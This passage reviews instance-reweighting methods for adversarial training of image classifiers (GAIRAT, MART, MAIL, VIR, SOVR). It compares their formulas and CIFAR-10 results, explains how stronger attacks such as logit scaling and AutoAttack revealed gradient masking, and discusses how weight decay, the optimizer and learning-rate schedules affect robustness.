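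The step count is also a rough measure of distance. The paper approximates the distance as κ times the step size, but its main experiments use a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.007. An attack that starts from the clean image can reach that limit in five steps, so κ values above five reflect how long the search took rather than how far the image moved. The algorithm also doesn't check the model's prediction after the tenth and last step, so an image first misclassified at that point gets the same κ as one that is never misclassified.

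GAIRAT weights all training examples equally at first, because the decision boundary is too crude early in training for κ to be very informative. This burn-in period lasted 60 of 120 epochs in the main experiment.

### MART: more weight on misclassified images

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which came slightly earlier, sorts images by how well the model classifies them without an attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10. The trained network still misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They then retrained it several times, each time changing how they treated either these images or an equal number of correctly classified ones. The table shows the effect on accuracy under PGD-20.

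| Change in training | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Large drop | Slight drop |
| FGSM instead of PGD-10 | Almost no change | Some drop |
| Added penalty for predictions that change under attack | Large gain | Smaller gain |

MART therefore puts its extra weight on the penalty. Write p(x) for the model's probabilities on the clean image and p(x′) for those on the attacked one. The loss is

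$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\!\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big)+\beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class, and the third is the weighted penalty. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets β to 6, following the original work. An image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.1 on the clean input has 18 times the penalty weight of an image at 0.95, but the first two terms have full weight for every image.

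The second term applies to all images, so the weighting alone can't account for any advantage of MART over PGD-AT. The exact weights may not matter much. In the GAIRAT paper, replacing MART's factor of 1 − p_y(x) with GAIRAT's weight based on κ hardly changed accuracy under PGD-20.

### MAIL: probability margins instead of step counts

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) kept GAIRAT's goal but replaced κ. With ten attack steps, κ can take only 11 values, and it depends on the path the attack follows. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary PGD got stuck after 14 steps and had not fooled the model after 50, so the image counted as highly robust under κ. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model on the same image at the 15th step.

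Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\qquad \omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(\mathrm{PM}-m)}}$$

Here m is the margin at which the weight is one half, and s sets how sharply the weight falls around that margin. Computing PM from the attacked image worked slightly better than computing it from the clean one, so the method uses the attacked image.

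MAIL-AT, the version for PGD-AT, uses s = 10 and m = −0.5. An image that the attack moves to the boundary has PM = 0 and a weight of 0.007, while an image that the attack makes the model misclassify with full confidence has PM = −1 and a weight of 0.993. MAIL-AT therefore gives the most weight to images that the model misclassifies with high confidence under attack.

MAIL-TRADES, the version for TRADES, applies the weight to the penalty. It sets s to 2 and m to 0, so the largest possible weight is only 7.4 times the smallest.

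The probability margin is continuous, but it still depends on where the attack ends. Rescaling the logits also changes the margin without moving the decision boundary, so it doesn't measure distance in pixel space.

### Vulnerability-aware weights

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, were partly concerned with differences between classes. They cite an earlier finding that ordinary training classified 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly, while the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network was about 17% for cats and 59% for ships. Their weight, called VIR, multiplies two measures of vulnerability and adds a constant:

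$$\omega=a\,e^{-b\,p_y(x)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),p(x')\big)+c$$

The exponential is large when the model has little confidence in the correct class of the clean image, and the divergence is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant c keeps secure images from losing all their weight. VIR-AT, which combines the weighting with PGD-AT, uses a = 7, b = 10 and c = 0.007. VIR-TRADES, which applies the weight to the penalty in TRADES, uses a = 8, b = 3 and c = 1.6.

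The four formulas differ most in how much they reduce the weight of secure images. The next table applies them to three hypothetical images in a two-class problem. Under attack, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.80 for the secure image, from 0.55 to 0.10 for the one near the boundary, and from 0.05 to 0.01 for the misclassified one. Their κ values are 10, 2 and 0, respectively.

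| Weight | Secure image | Image near the boundary | Misclassified image | Near-boundary weight divided by secure weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, λ = −1 | 0.000006 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | About 160,000 |
| MAIL-AT | 0.00002 | 0.953 | 0.992 | About 57,000 |
| MART, penalty only | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 9 |
| VIR-AT | 0.0070 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 3.5 |

GAIRAT and MAIL normalize their weights, so only the ratios within a row are meaningful for these two methods. VIR's published algorithm does not normalize its weights, which can be far below 1. Switching them on after 75 epochs may therefore also shrink the updates, much as a lower learning rate would.

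### The reported gains under PGD

All these methods did better than their baselines when tested with PGD on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The MART figures come from the MAIL experiments, and the others come from the papers that proposed the methods.

| Method | PGD test | Clean, baseline | Clean, reweighted | Robust, baseline | Robust, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 20 steps | 86.92% | 85.75% | 51.96% | 57.81% |
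| GAIRAT with TRADES | 20 steps | 84.88% | 86.99% | 56.43% | 63.32% |
| MART | 100 steps | 87.80% | 84.76% | 49.43% | 55.61% |
| MAIL-AT | 100 steps | 87.80% | 84.83% | 49.43% | 58.86% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 100 steps | 86.36% | 84.00% | 54.88% | 57.40% |
| VIR-AT | 100 steps | 86.17% | 87.13% | 54.45% | 59.82% |
| VIR-TRADES | 100 steps | 85.20% | 84.95% | 54.81% | 57.56% |

Gains of two and a half to nine points are large for this field, but many of them disappeared in retests under stronger attacks. Even under PGD, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. MAIL-AT leads PGD-AT by 9.4 points in its own paper but by 4.4 in the VIR comparison, where PGD-AT scored higher than it did in the MAIL-AT paper. The VIR paper's figure for MAIL-AT is identical to the original, although the two papers list networks of slightly different depth, so it was probably copied rather than measured again.

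The GAIRAT result in the first row used λ = 0, which is somewhat milder than the λ = −1 used with TRADES. Images with κ = 5 then get a weight of 0.5, but those with κ = 10 still get only 0.00005. For both rows, the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which tends to inflate the figures for both the baseline and the new method.

GAIRAT's advantage under PGD didn't carry over to harder datasets. In experiments by Fakorede and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT on CIFAR-100 reached 25.74% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 28.57% for PGD-AT. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under PGD-20 was 17.21% with GAIRAT and 23.96% with PGD-AT.

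The same team tested VIR's two factors separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Giving more weight to images whose clean version the model classified with low confidence raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.58% to 54.50%. Weighting only by how much the attack changed the prediction lowered it to 51.17%. Using both factors raised it to 56.42%. The second factor seems to help mainly by correcting the first, for example by lowering the weight of images that the model gets wrong with or without an attack.

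### Do images near the boundary matter more?

The claim that networks lack the capacity to fit all the attacked training images is the weakest part of the case for reweighting. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that deep networks have enough capacity to memorize such images. The GAIRAT experiments lasted only 100 epochs, so slow optimization could also explain the remaining training error.

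Reduced overfitting could also explain GAIRAT's training curves, whether or not the method uses the model's capacity better. Compared with PGD-AT, GAIRAT had a higher error on attacked training images but a lower error on PGD-attacked test images.

There is better evidence that images differ in difficulty. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) measured the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. With PGD-AT, the margins formed two clusters, one well above zero and one close to zero. Reweighting is supposed to help the images in the cluster close to zero. That cluster is also evidence against the blocking effect, because it means the loss still separates hard images from easy ones.

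Kanai and colleagues found that the images' margins formed a single cluster near zero when models were trained with GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA. These methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the hard ones.

A simplified model in the same paper helps explain why. Suppose training could adjust the logits of one image directly, with no other images competing for the network's weights. After a long training time t, cross-entropy with weight w produces a logit margin of about

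$$\log(C\,w\,t)$$

where C is the number of classes. The weight appears only in the product wt, so doubling it has the same effect as training for twice as long, and adds just log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin. In a real network, images do compete, and a larger weight can decide which of them wins. The model still suggests that weight is an inefficient way to enlarge a margin.

Kanai and colleagues therefore changed the loss for hard images instead of its weight. Their one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

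$$-z_y+\sum_k\log\!\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

In the simplified model, this loss eventually produces twice the margin that cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. On CIFAR-10, using it only for images with small margins increased those margins and improved robustness, including against AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim) also reports gains from a stronger penalty on vulnerable images. Both results support treating hard images differently, though neither is evidence for just increasing the weight on their cross-entropy.

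Other researchers argue that misclassified images should count for less. *A3T* (2022) attributes these errors to nearby images of another class. Its method attacks misclassified images to lower their loss, so that they have less effect on the decision boundary. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that making the model's clean and attacked predictions agree can be unnecessary or even harmful when the model misclassifies the image. MART's penalty encourages this agreement, most strongly for misclassified images.

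### Heavier weights and softer attacks

Reweighting gives vulnerable images more influence, whereas FAT and most methods with individual budgets attack them less strongly. The two approaches can be compatible because an image may matter for training without needing a strong attack. In the MART experiment, a weak attack on the misclassified images was enough, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggested the same for correctly classified images very close to the boundary.

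Giving an example more weight can also partly cancel the effect of weakening its attack. A full-strength attack might lower p_y, the model's probability for the correct class, to 0.1, which gives a gradient of magnitude 0.9 on that class's logit. If the attack stops near the boundary, where p_y is about 0.5, the magnitude falls to 0.5, and a weight of 1.8 would bring it back to 0.9.

The GAIRAT paper tested the combination on a WRN-32-10. Adding GAIRAT's weights to FAT raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.24% to 56.21% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.16% to 88.59%. However, this version of FAT allowed up to six extra steps after the model's first mistake, enough for the attack to use the whole budget on almost any image. With a ResNet-18, reweighting did not help when FAT allowed only one to three extra steps. The paper's explanation is that FAT with few extra steps makes training images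 secure more slowly, so secure images are less likely to crowd out vulnerable ones.

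## Why did reweighted models fail under stronger attacks?

GAIRAT's lead over PGD-AT disappeared when a test attack multiplied the model's logits by ten. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) used GAIRAT's published code to train a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 alone. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies every logit by a constant α before computing the probabilities. This changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the model's decisions.

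The table shows their results at α = 10. PGD+ is a longer attack, with 40 steps and five restarts. An image counts as wrong if any of the 200 altered versions fools the model.

| Training | PGD-20, published | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+, published | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

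Scaling lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by about ten points but made the attack weaker against PGD-AT and FAT. The comparison isn't exact, because the unscaled figures come from earlier papers and the scaled ones from new tests, partly on different models. In the abstract, GAIRAT's accuracy falls from 55% to 44%, and the 55% is probably the retrained model's accuracy without scaling. When Hitaj and colleagues varied the scaling factor α from 0.01 to 100, PGD-AT and FAT were least accurate at α = 1, which is ordinary PGD, and GAIRAT at α = 10.

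A longer attack had not revealed the problem. During the public review of their paper, the GAIRAT researchers pointed out that a test with 200 very small PGD steps hardly lowered the model's accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues accept that result but treat it as a sign of gradient masking.

### Why scaling strengthens the attack on GAIRAT

Hitaj and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's weights bias the model in a way that weakens its gradients, and that scaling the logits restores the gradients. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment with rescaled logits, but that experiment divided the logits, while the attack by Hitaj and colleagues multiplies them. Multiplying the logits of a correctly classified image makes the model more confident, and gradients vanish when a model is extremely confident. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a stronger gradient in the same direction would produce the same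 step.

The formula for cross-entropy suggests a different explanation, which is a derivation and not a claim from their paper. As shown earlier, the gradient of cross-entropy pushes the image towards a weighted average of the wrong classes. With scaled logits, the weight of wrong class i is

$$q_i(\alpha)=\frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

A larger α shifts the weight towards the highest-scoring wrong class. The table applies the formula to two invented predictions, each with ten classes.

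| Prediction | Correct class's logit | Wrong classes' logits | Top rival's weight, α = 1 | Top rival's weight, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.6 and seven at 0 | 20% | 88% |
| Peaked | 6.0 | 4.0, 2.0 and seven at 0 | 79% | Nearly 100% |

For the flat prediction, ordinary PGD gives the top wrong class only a fifth of the weight. The other eight wrong classes may push the pixels in different directions, so the attack can use up its budget without reaching any wrong class. Scaling makes the attack concentrate on the class it is most likely to reach. Adding steps doesn't, because each step still follows the same average.

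For the peaked prediction, PGD already concentrates on the top rival class, so scaling the logits helps little and can cause rounding errors. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its scaled logit is more than about 17 above the others. The gradient then loses the push away from the correct class. With a scaled lead of about 100, the pushes towards the wrong classes vanish as well. This could explain why scaling weakened the attack on PGD-AT and FAT, a result that Hitaj and colleagues also attribute to weaker gradients.

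Other experiments can test this derivation. At α = 10, the attack's objective differs from the hard logit margin by at most (ln 9)/10, or 0.22, in units of the original logits. An attack on the hard margin should therefore lower GAIRAT's accuracy about as much as scaling does. In their 2023 work on vulnerability-aware weights (VIR), Fakorede and colleagues reported that a WRN-34-10 trained with GAIRAT had 57.09% accuracy under PGD-100 and 44.96% under the margin-based C&W attack. The C&W result is close to the 43.89% that Hitaj and colleagues found by scaling. For PGD-AT, accuracy was slightly higher under C&W than under PGD-100.

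GAIRAT's predictions also seem to be flat. Kanai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GAIRAT and MART models spread their probability over many classes. In their own measurements, GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods compared, which they give as the reason that these models resist PGD. A small gradient alone can't stop a signed step, which ignores the gradient's size. But the gradient is scaled by 1 − p_y, which is large for a flat prediction, so a small gradient suggests that the contributions of the different logits partly cancel.

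### Retests under AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that AutoAttack would also lower GAIRAT's accuracy but hadn't run it. Two later papers report GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack, each with a PGD-AT baseline trained for that paper. The table shows their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs in the first paper and four in the second.

| Training | ResNet-18, Kanai and colleagues | ResNet-18, Fakorede and colleagues | WRN-34-10, Kanai and colleagues | WRN-34-10, Fakorede and colleagues |
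|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.0% | 47.9% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| MART | 46.9% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| MAIL-AT | 39.6% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 32.9% | 41.8% | 42.3% |

The two groups' PGD-AT results are almost identical, which makes the comparison more reliable. GAIRAT was 10 to 15 points less robust than PGD-AT, MAIL was 4 to 9 points less robust, and MART was at most 1.5 points less robust. Fakorede and colleagues also ran a second ensemble of attacks on the same models, and the results were within 0.4 points of those from AutoAttack.

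The difference between the two GAIRAT results on ResNet-18 may come from the weighting parameter λ. Kanai and colleagues set λ to 3, so an image that passes eight of the ten checks during the attack still gets half the maximum weight. Fakorede and colleagues report a λ of −1, which gives such an image almost no weight. The lower λ did worse on ResNet-18 but not on the larger network.

GAIRAT and MAIL also trailed PGD-AT on SVHN and CIFAR-100 in both papers, and on Tiny ImageNet in the second. MART led PGD-AT by 1.3 points on SVHN in one paper but trailed it by 2.6 in the other, and led by 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet.

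Gowal and colleagues found something similar in 2020. Under their strong attacks, MART trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 51.93% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy was four points lower. With 500,000 extra images, the two were nearly level at 58.25% and 58.41%. Their large MART model lost more than ten points when the test changed from PGD-20 to stronger attacks, so PGD can greatly overstate MART's robustness even when the model is decent.

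The GAIRAT researchers also trained a model with extra pseudo-labelled images. It kept about 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to Hitaj and colleagues, who did not test their scaling attack on it. The 59% is a real result, but it is little evidence for reweighting, because Gowal and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with 500,000 extra images and no reweighting. The model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the source of GAIRAT's extra images, scores 59.53% on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

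### Why the models were less robust than PGD-AT

Averaging over the wrong classes explains why PGD overestimated these models' robustness, but not why they ended up less robust than PGD-AT. Kanai and colleagues attribute that to small logit margins. On the smaller network, the average margin they measured on attacked CIFAR-10 training images at the end of training was 3.66 for PGD-AT, 3.46 for MART, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL.

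GAIRAT and MAIL produce small margins because they give little weight to images that already withstand the training attack comfortably, so training does little to move those images further from the boundary. The images then lack the extra margin needed to withstand a stronger attack.

Kanai and colleagues make the link between margins and robustness precise. Suppose that changing every pixel channel by at most ε can change logit k by at most L_kε. An attack can then raise a wrong class's logit and lower the correct one by limited amounts, so the model is certain to withstand every attack within the budget if

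$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)\;\ge\;(L_{\max}+L_y)\,\varepsilon$$

where L_max is the largest of the constants. Suppose the margin is 2, L_max is 40 and L_y is 30. With a budget of 8/255, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so the image might be vulnerable. With a margin of 3, it would be safe.

The margin therefore matters only in relation to how steeply the logits change. Multiplying all the logits by ten would multiply both the margin and the steepness by ten and leave the model just as robust. This may be why the average margin is an imperfect guide to robustness. Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT), another reweighting method in the comparison, had a smaller average margin than MART on the small network but was more robust under AutoAttack.

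The constants are hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the logits' gradients at each image instead and counted the images that failed the condition. Models with many such images tended to have low accuracy under AutoAttack, and most of the reweighted models had more of them than PGD-AT. The count is only an estimate, because the logits may change faster elsewhere in the permitted region.

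Fakorede and colleagues tested VIR's two factors separately, which gives more direct evidence that the weights are responsible. The first factor depends on the model's confidence in the clean image. When it is used alone, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.05 gets about 8,000 times the weight of one at 0.95. The table shows the PGD-100 figures given earlier alongside the results under stronger attacks.

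| Weights in PGD-AT | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% |
| First factor only | 54.50% | 49.61% | 45.48% |
| Full VIR weight | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% |

The extreme weights raised accuracy under PGD-100 but lowered it by 2.4 points under AutoAttack. The training attack and the rest of the setup stayed the same, so the weights must have caused both changes, though part of the effect may come from the change in the overall size of the updates. The full version, whose weights are much less extreme, avoided the loss under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues likewise argue that GAIRAT and MAIL failed because they gave secure images too little influence.

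### Changing the loss instead of the weight

Kanai and colleagues still wanted training to focus on hard images, but without shrinking the margins of easy ones. Their remedy, switching one-vs-the-rest loss (SOVR), applies the one-vs-the-rest loss described earlier to only part of each batch:

1. Attack every image with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy.
2. Rank the attacked images by logit margin.
3. Use the one-vs-the-rest loss, multiplied by a constant λ, for the M% with the smallest margins.
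4. Use ordinary cross-entropy for the rest.

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, M is 40 and λ is 0.4. A λ below 1 doesn't necessarily make the hard images count for less, because the one-vs-the-rest loss is larger than cross-entropy (about four times as large for random logits). The method needs no extra attack, and sorting a batch takes almost no time.

Raising M steadily increased the margins, but it also widened the gap between training and test robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at M = 40 and fell when more images used the new loss, so larger margins on the training images helped only up to a point.

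The table gives AutoAttack results. TSOVR is a version for TRADES that uses the switching loss on the clean images.

| Setting | PGD-AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% |
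| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 with AWP | 55.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 with a million generated images | 59.3% | 60.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% |

SOVR improved on PGD-AT in every row, usually by one to three points. The gains remained with AWP and extra data, which suggests that they don't depend on a weak baseline. TSOVR's gains over TRADES were smaller, between 0.4 and 1.4 points. On the small CIFAR-10 network, SOVR was 1.6 points less accurate than PGD-AT under PGD-100 but 1.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made SOVR look worse.

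Some of the advantage may come from tuning. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, Kanai and colleagues searched a grid of values for M and λ and chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test images. However, they report that SOVR matched or beat PGD-AT under AutoAttack at every setting of M and λ they tried.

### Which reweighting methods have held up?

Several milder weighting schemes avoid the large losses of GAIRAT and MAIL, but most give little improvement over equal weights.

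For example, VIR-AT, the version of VIR for PGD-AT, is about as robust as PGD-AT itself. On the wide network, it led PGD-AT by 5.4 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.04 points under AutoAttack. On the small network, its lead under AutoAttack was 0.29 points, which is within the variation between runs. It was also level with PGD-AT on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

VIR-TRADES looks much better, beating TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.7 points on the small CIFAR-10 network, 1.5 on the wide one and 4.4 on SVHN. But it also penalizes changed predictions more heavily on every image, which may explain part of the gain. Fakorede and colleagues multiply the TRADES penalty by 5 and then by a weight of at least 1.6, so its coefficient is never below 8 once the weighting starts. Their TRADES baseline uses a coefficient of 4 on the small network and 6 on the wide one. The gain was larger on the small network, where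 the coefficients differ more, and clean accuracy fell slightly on both networks, as expected from a stronger penalty. Training TRADES with a uniform coefficient of 8 or more would show how much of the gain comes from treating images differently.

EWAT gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions, but adds this weight to a base of 1, so no image is ignored. In Kanai and colleagues' tests, it matched PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and beat it by two points on SVHN. But it used a different learning-rate schedule, so the weights may not explain the SVHN gain.

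MART is still used, mainly as a baseline, as in MLS-Bench and in Wang and Liu's 2025 tests, where it matched PGD-AT under AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it with cross-entropy and TRADES as a possible training objective. The paper's own method addresses a different problem, trying to keep useful information from an image's background while removing misleading associations. It adjusts the strength of this correction for each image rather than the weight of the image's loss.

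Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, who worked on VIR, have also moved from weights to a change in the loss. Their *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) argues that training on PGD examples can make a model too specialized in resisting PGD. It takes the measure of spread from their rule for setting perturbation budgets and uses it as a reward, which grows as the correct class's probability moves away from the others. The reward applies only to attacked images that the model classifies correctly, because on a misclassified image the model could increase the spread by making the correct class even less probable. Unlike GAIRAT's weights, this reward keeps raising the model's confidence in images that are already secure. The paper reports better accuracy under C&W and AutoAttack when the reward is added to PGD-AT or TRADES.

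### Checks that would have exposed the problem

Researchers can test for this kind of masking without running the full AutoAttack. The table uses results from Kanai and colleagues to show how well three other attacks would have worked on the small CIFAR-10 network. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points instead of computing it directly.

| Training | PGD-100, cross-entropy | PGD-100, C&W loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
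|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MAIL-AT | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |

Changing the attack's loss is the most useful check that takes little computation. It needs no more than another PGD run, and it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 22 points and MAIL's by 13, compared with 2.5 for PGD-AT. It also moved MART from ahead of PGD-AT to slightly behind it.

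Logit scaling needs one PGD run for each value of α. The values tested should include some above 1, which strengthen the attack on models with flat predictions, and some below 1, which strengthen it on extremely confident models.

SPSA found more errors than PGD in the GAIRAT and MAIL models, the same sign of masking that Square Attack had revealed in feature scattering. Fakorede and colleagues also saw this sign in GAIRAT with Square Attack, under which a WRN-34-10 had 51.97% accuracy, compared with 57.09% under PGD-100. SPSA takes more computation than Square Attack, however. Kanai and colleagues used 100 steps with 256 samples per step, so attacking one image takes at least 25,600 evaluations of the model, compared with at most 5,000 for Square Attack.

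None of these checks would have detected MMA's weakness. Its accuracy was similar under both PGD losses and higher under SPSA, as expected for a model without masking, but AutoAttack lowered it to 37.2%. A simple safeguard is to run AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 test images. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of more than ten points but too large to rank two similar methods.

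## How much do the results depend on the rest of the training setup?

PGD-AT is the baseline in nearly every experiment on training attacks, so its scores across papers indicate how much the rest of the setup matters. Six research groups cited earlier report AutoAttack accuracies between 45.97% and 48.58% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A seventh, Hou and Liu, got 31.29% with unusually low weight decay. Even without that outlier, the scores span 2.6 points, more than most of the gains reported for new attacks.

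### Twenty-one published setups

In 2020, Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings behind 21 adversarial training papers.

| Setting | Values in the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Length of training | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine, 0.0005 in eight |
| Stopping before robust accuracy declines | Two papers |

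Networks often lose robustness in late epochs, but 19 of the 21 papers let training run to the end of its schedule. The other two stop early. The original TRADES paper ends training at epoch 76, one epoch after cutting the learning rate, and *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) recommends choosing the epoch by PGD accuracy on validation images.

These two papers also differ in other settings. The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002 and starts the attack from Gaussian noise, while Rice and colleagues use 0.0005 and start it from uniform noise. The two papers also run the network's normalization layers differently during the attack. Pang and colleagues found that switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about five points.

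### Weight decay and the optimizer

Weight decay accounts for most of that difference. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with PGD-AT and changed only this setting:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy rose by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack from the lowest value to the highest. Clean accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

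Networks trained with less weight decay learned faster but began to overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tried cutting the learning rate at epoch 40 instead of epoch 100, just before the overfitting began. The networks with low weight decay were still less robust, so the timing of the cut can't explain the whole gap in robustness.

Weight decay can even reverse the ranking of two methods. With the settings of Rice and colleagues, PGD-AT reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, slightly ahead of the 51.54% for TRADES with its original weight decay and normalization mode. When both methods used a weight decay of 0.0005 and the same normalization mode, TRADES led by 53.80% to 51.93%. (The paper's text puts the benefit of higher weight decay for TRADES at about four points, but its tables show gains of 2.0 to 3.8.)

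The effect was much smaller in another experiment from the same year. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 and found almost the same robust accuracy with a weight decay of 0.0001 (50.72%) as with 0.0005 (50.80%). Accuracy dropped only at extreme values, to 45.74% with no weight decay and 47.61% with 0.005. The two experiments used different networks, learning-rate schedules and software, and neither paper explains the disagreement. A weight decay of 0.0005 worked well in both, so it is a safe default, but the seven-point effect may be specific to one setup.

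The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, also matters. A ResNet-18 trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum reached 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.87% and 44.04% when trained using Adam. Pang and colleagues list only one initial learning rate for Adam, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

Batch size matters mainly through its interaction with the learning rate. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 512 on the WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. When they also multiplied the learning rate by four, accuracy was 55.49%.

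### Normalization during the attack

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, it computes the mean and variance of the current batch and updates a running average of each. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages, as the finished network does at test time.

The inner attack can run in either mode. In training mode, every attack step adds the statistics of a partly attacked batch to the running average. With ten steps, ten of the eleven passes for each weight update use images the attack has not finished altering, so the stored average reflects a mixture of images instead of only the final attacked ones.

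Pang and colleagues tested batch normalization in training mode and in evaluation mode while generating adversarial examples, and found that the choice had little effect on robustness. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. They recommend evaluation mode because it keeps images from the attack's intermediate steps out of batch normalization's running statistics.

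### Learning rate, training length and weight averaging

Gowal and colleagues compared three learning-rate schedules. Their usual stepped schedule cuts the rate suddenly at two points, while the cosine and exponential schedules lower it gradually.

| Schedule | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cosine | 47.49% | 57.87% |
| Exponential | 47.73% | 56.56% |

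The best schedule depends on the rest of the setup. The stepped schedule led the cosine one by 3.31 points on CIFAR-10 alone but by 0.54 with extra images. With extra images, weight averaging and a much larger network, the cosine schedule led by 0.24 points. Gowal and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned versions of the gradual schedules might exist.

Training for too long reduced the robustness of even the best checkpoint from each run. With CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy was 49.89% for runs of 100 epochs, 50.80% for 200 and 50.16% for 400. With extra images, robust accuracy was highest for runs of 400 epochs and 1.43 points lower for 800.

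Weight averaging is a cheap way to reduce this sensitivity. After each update, the training code also updates a second set of weights, θ′, which it uses only for testing:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

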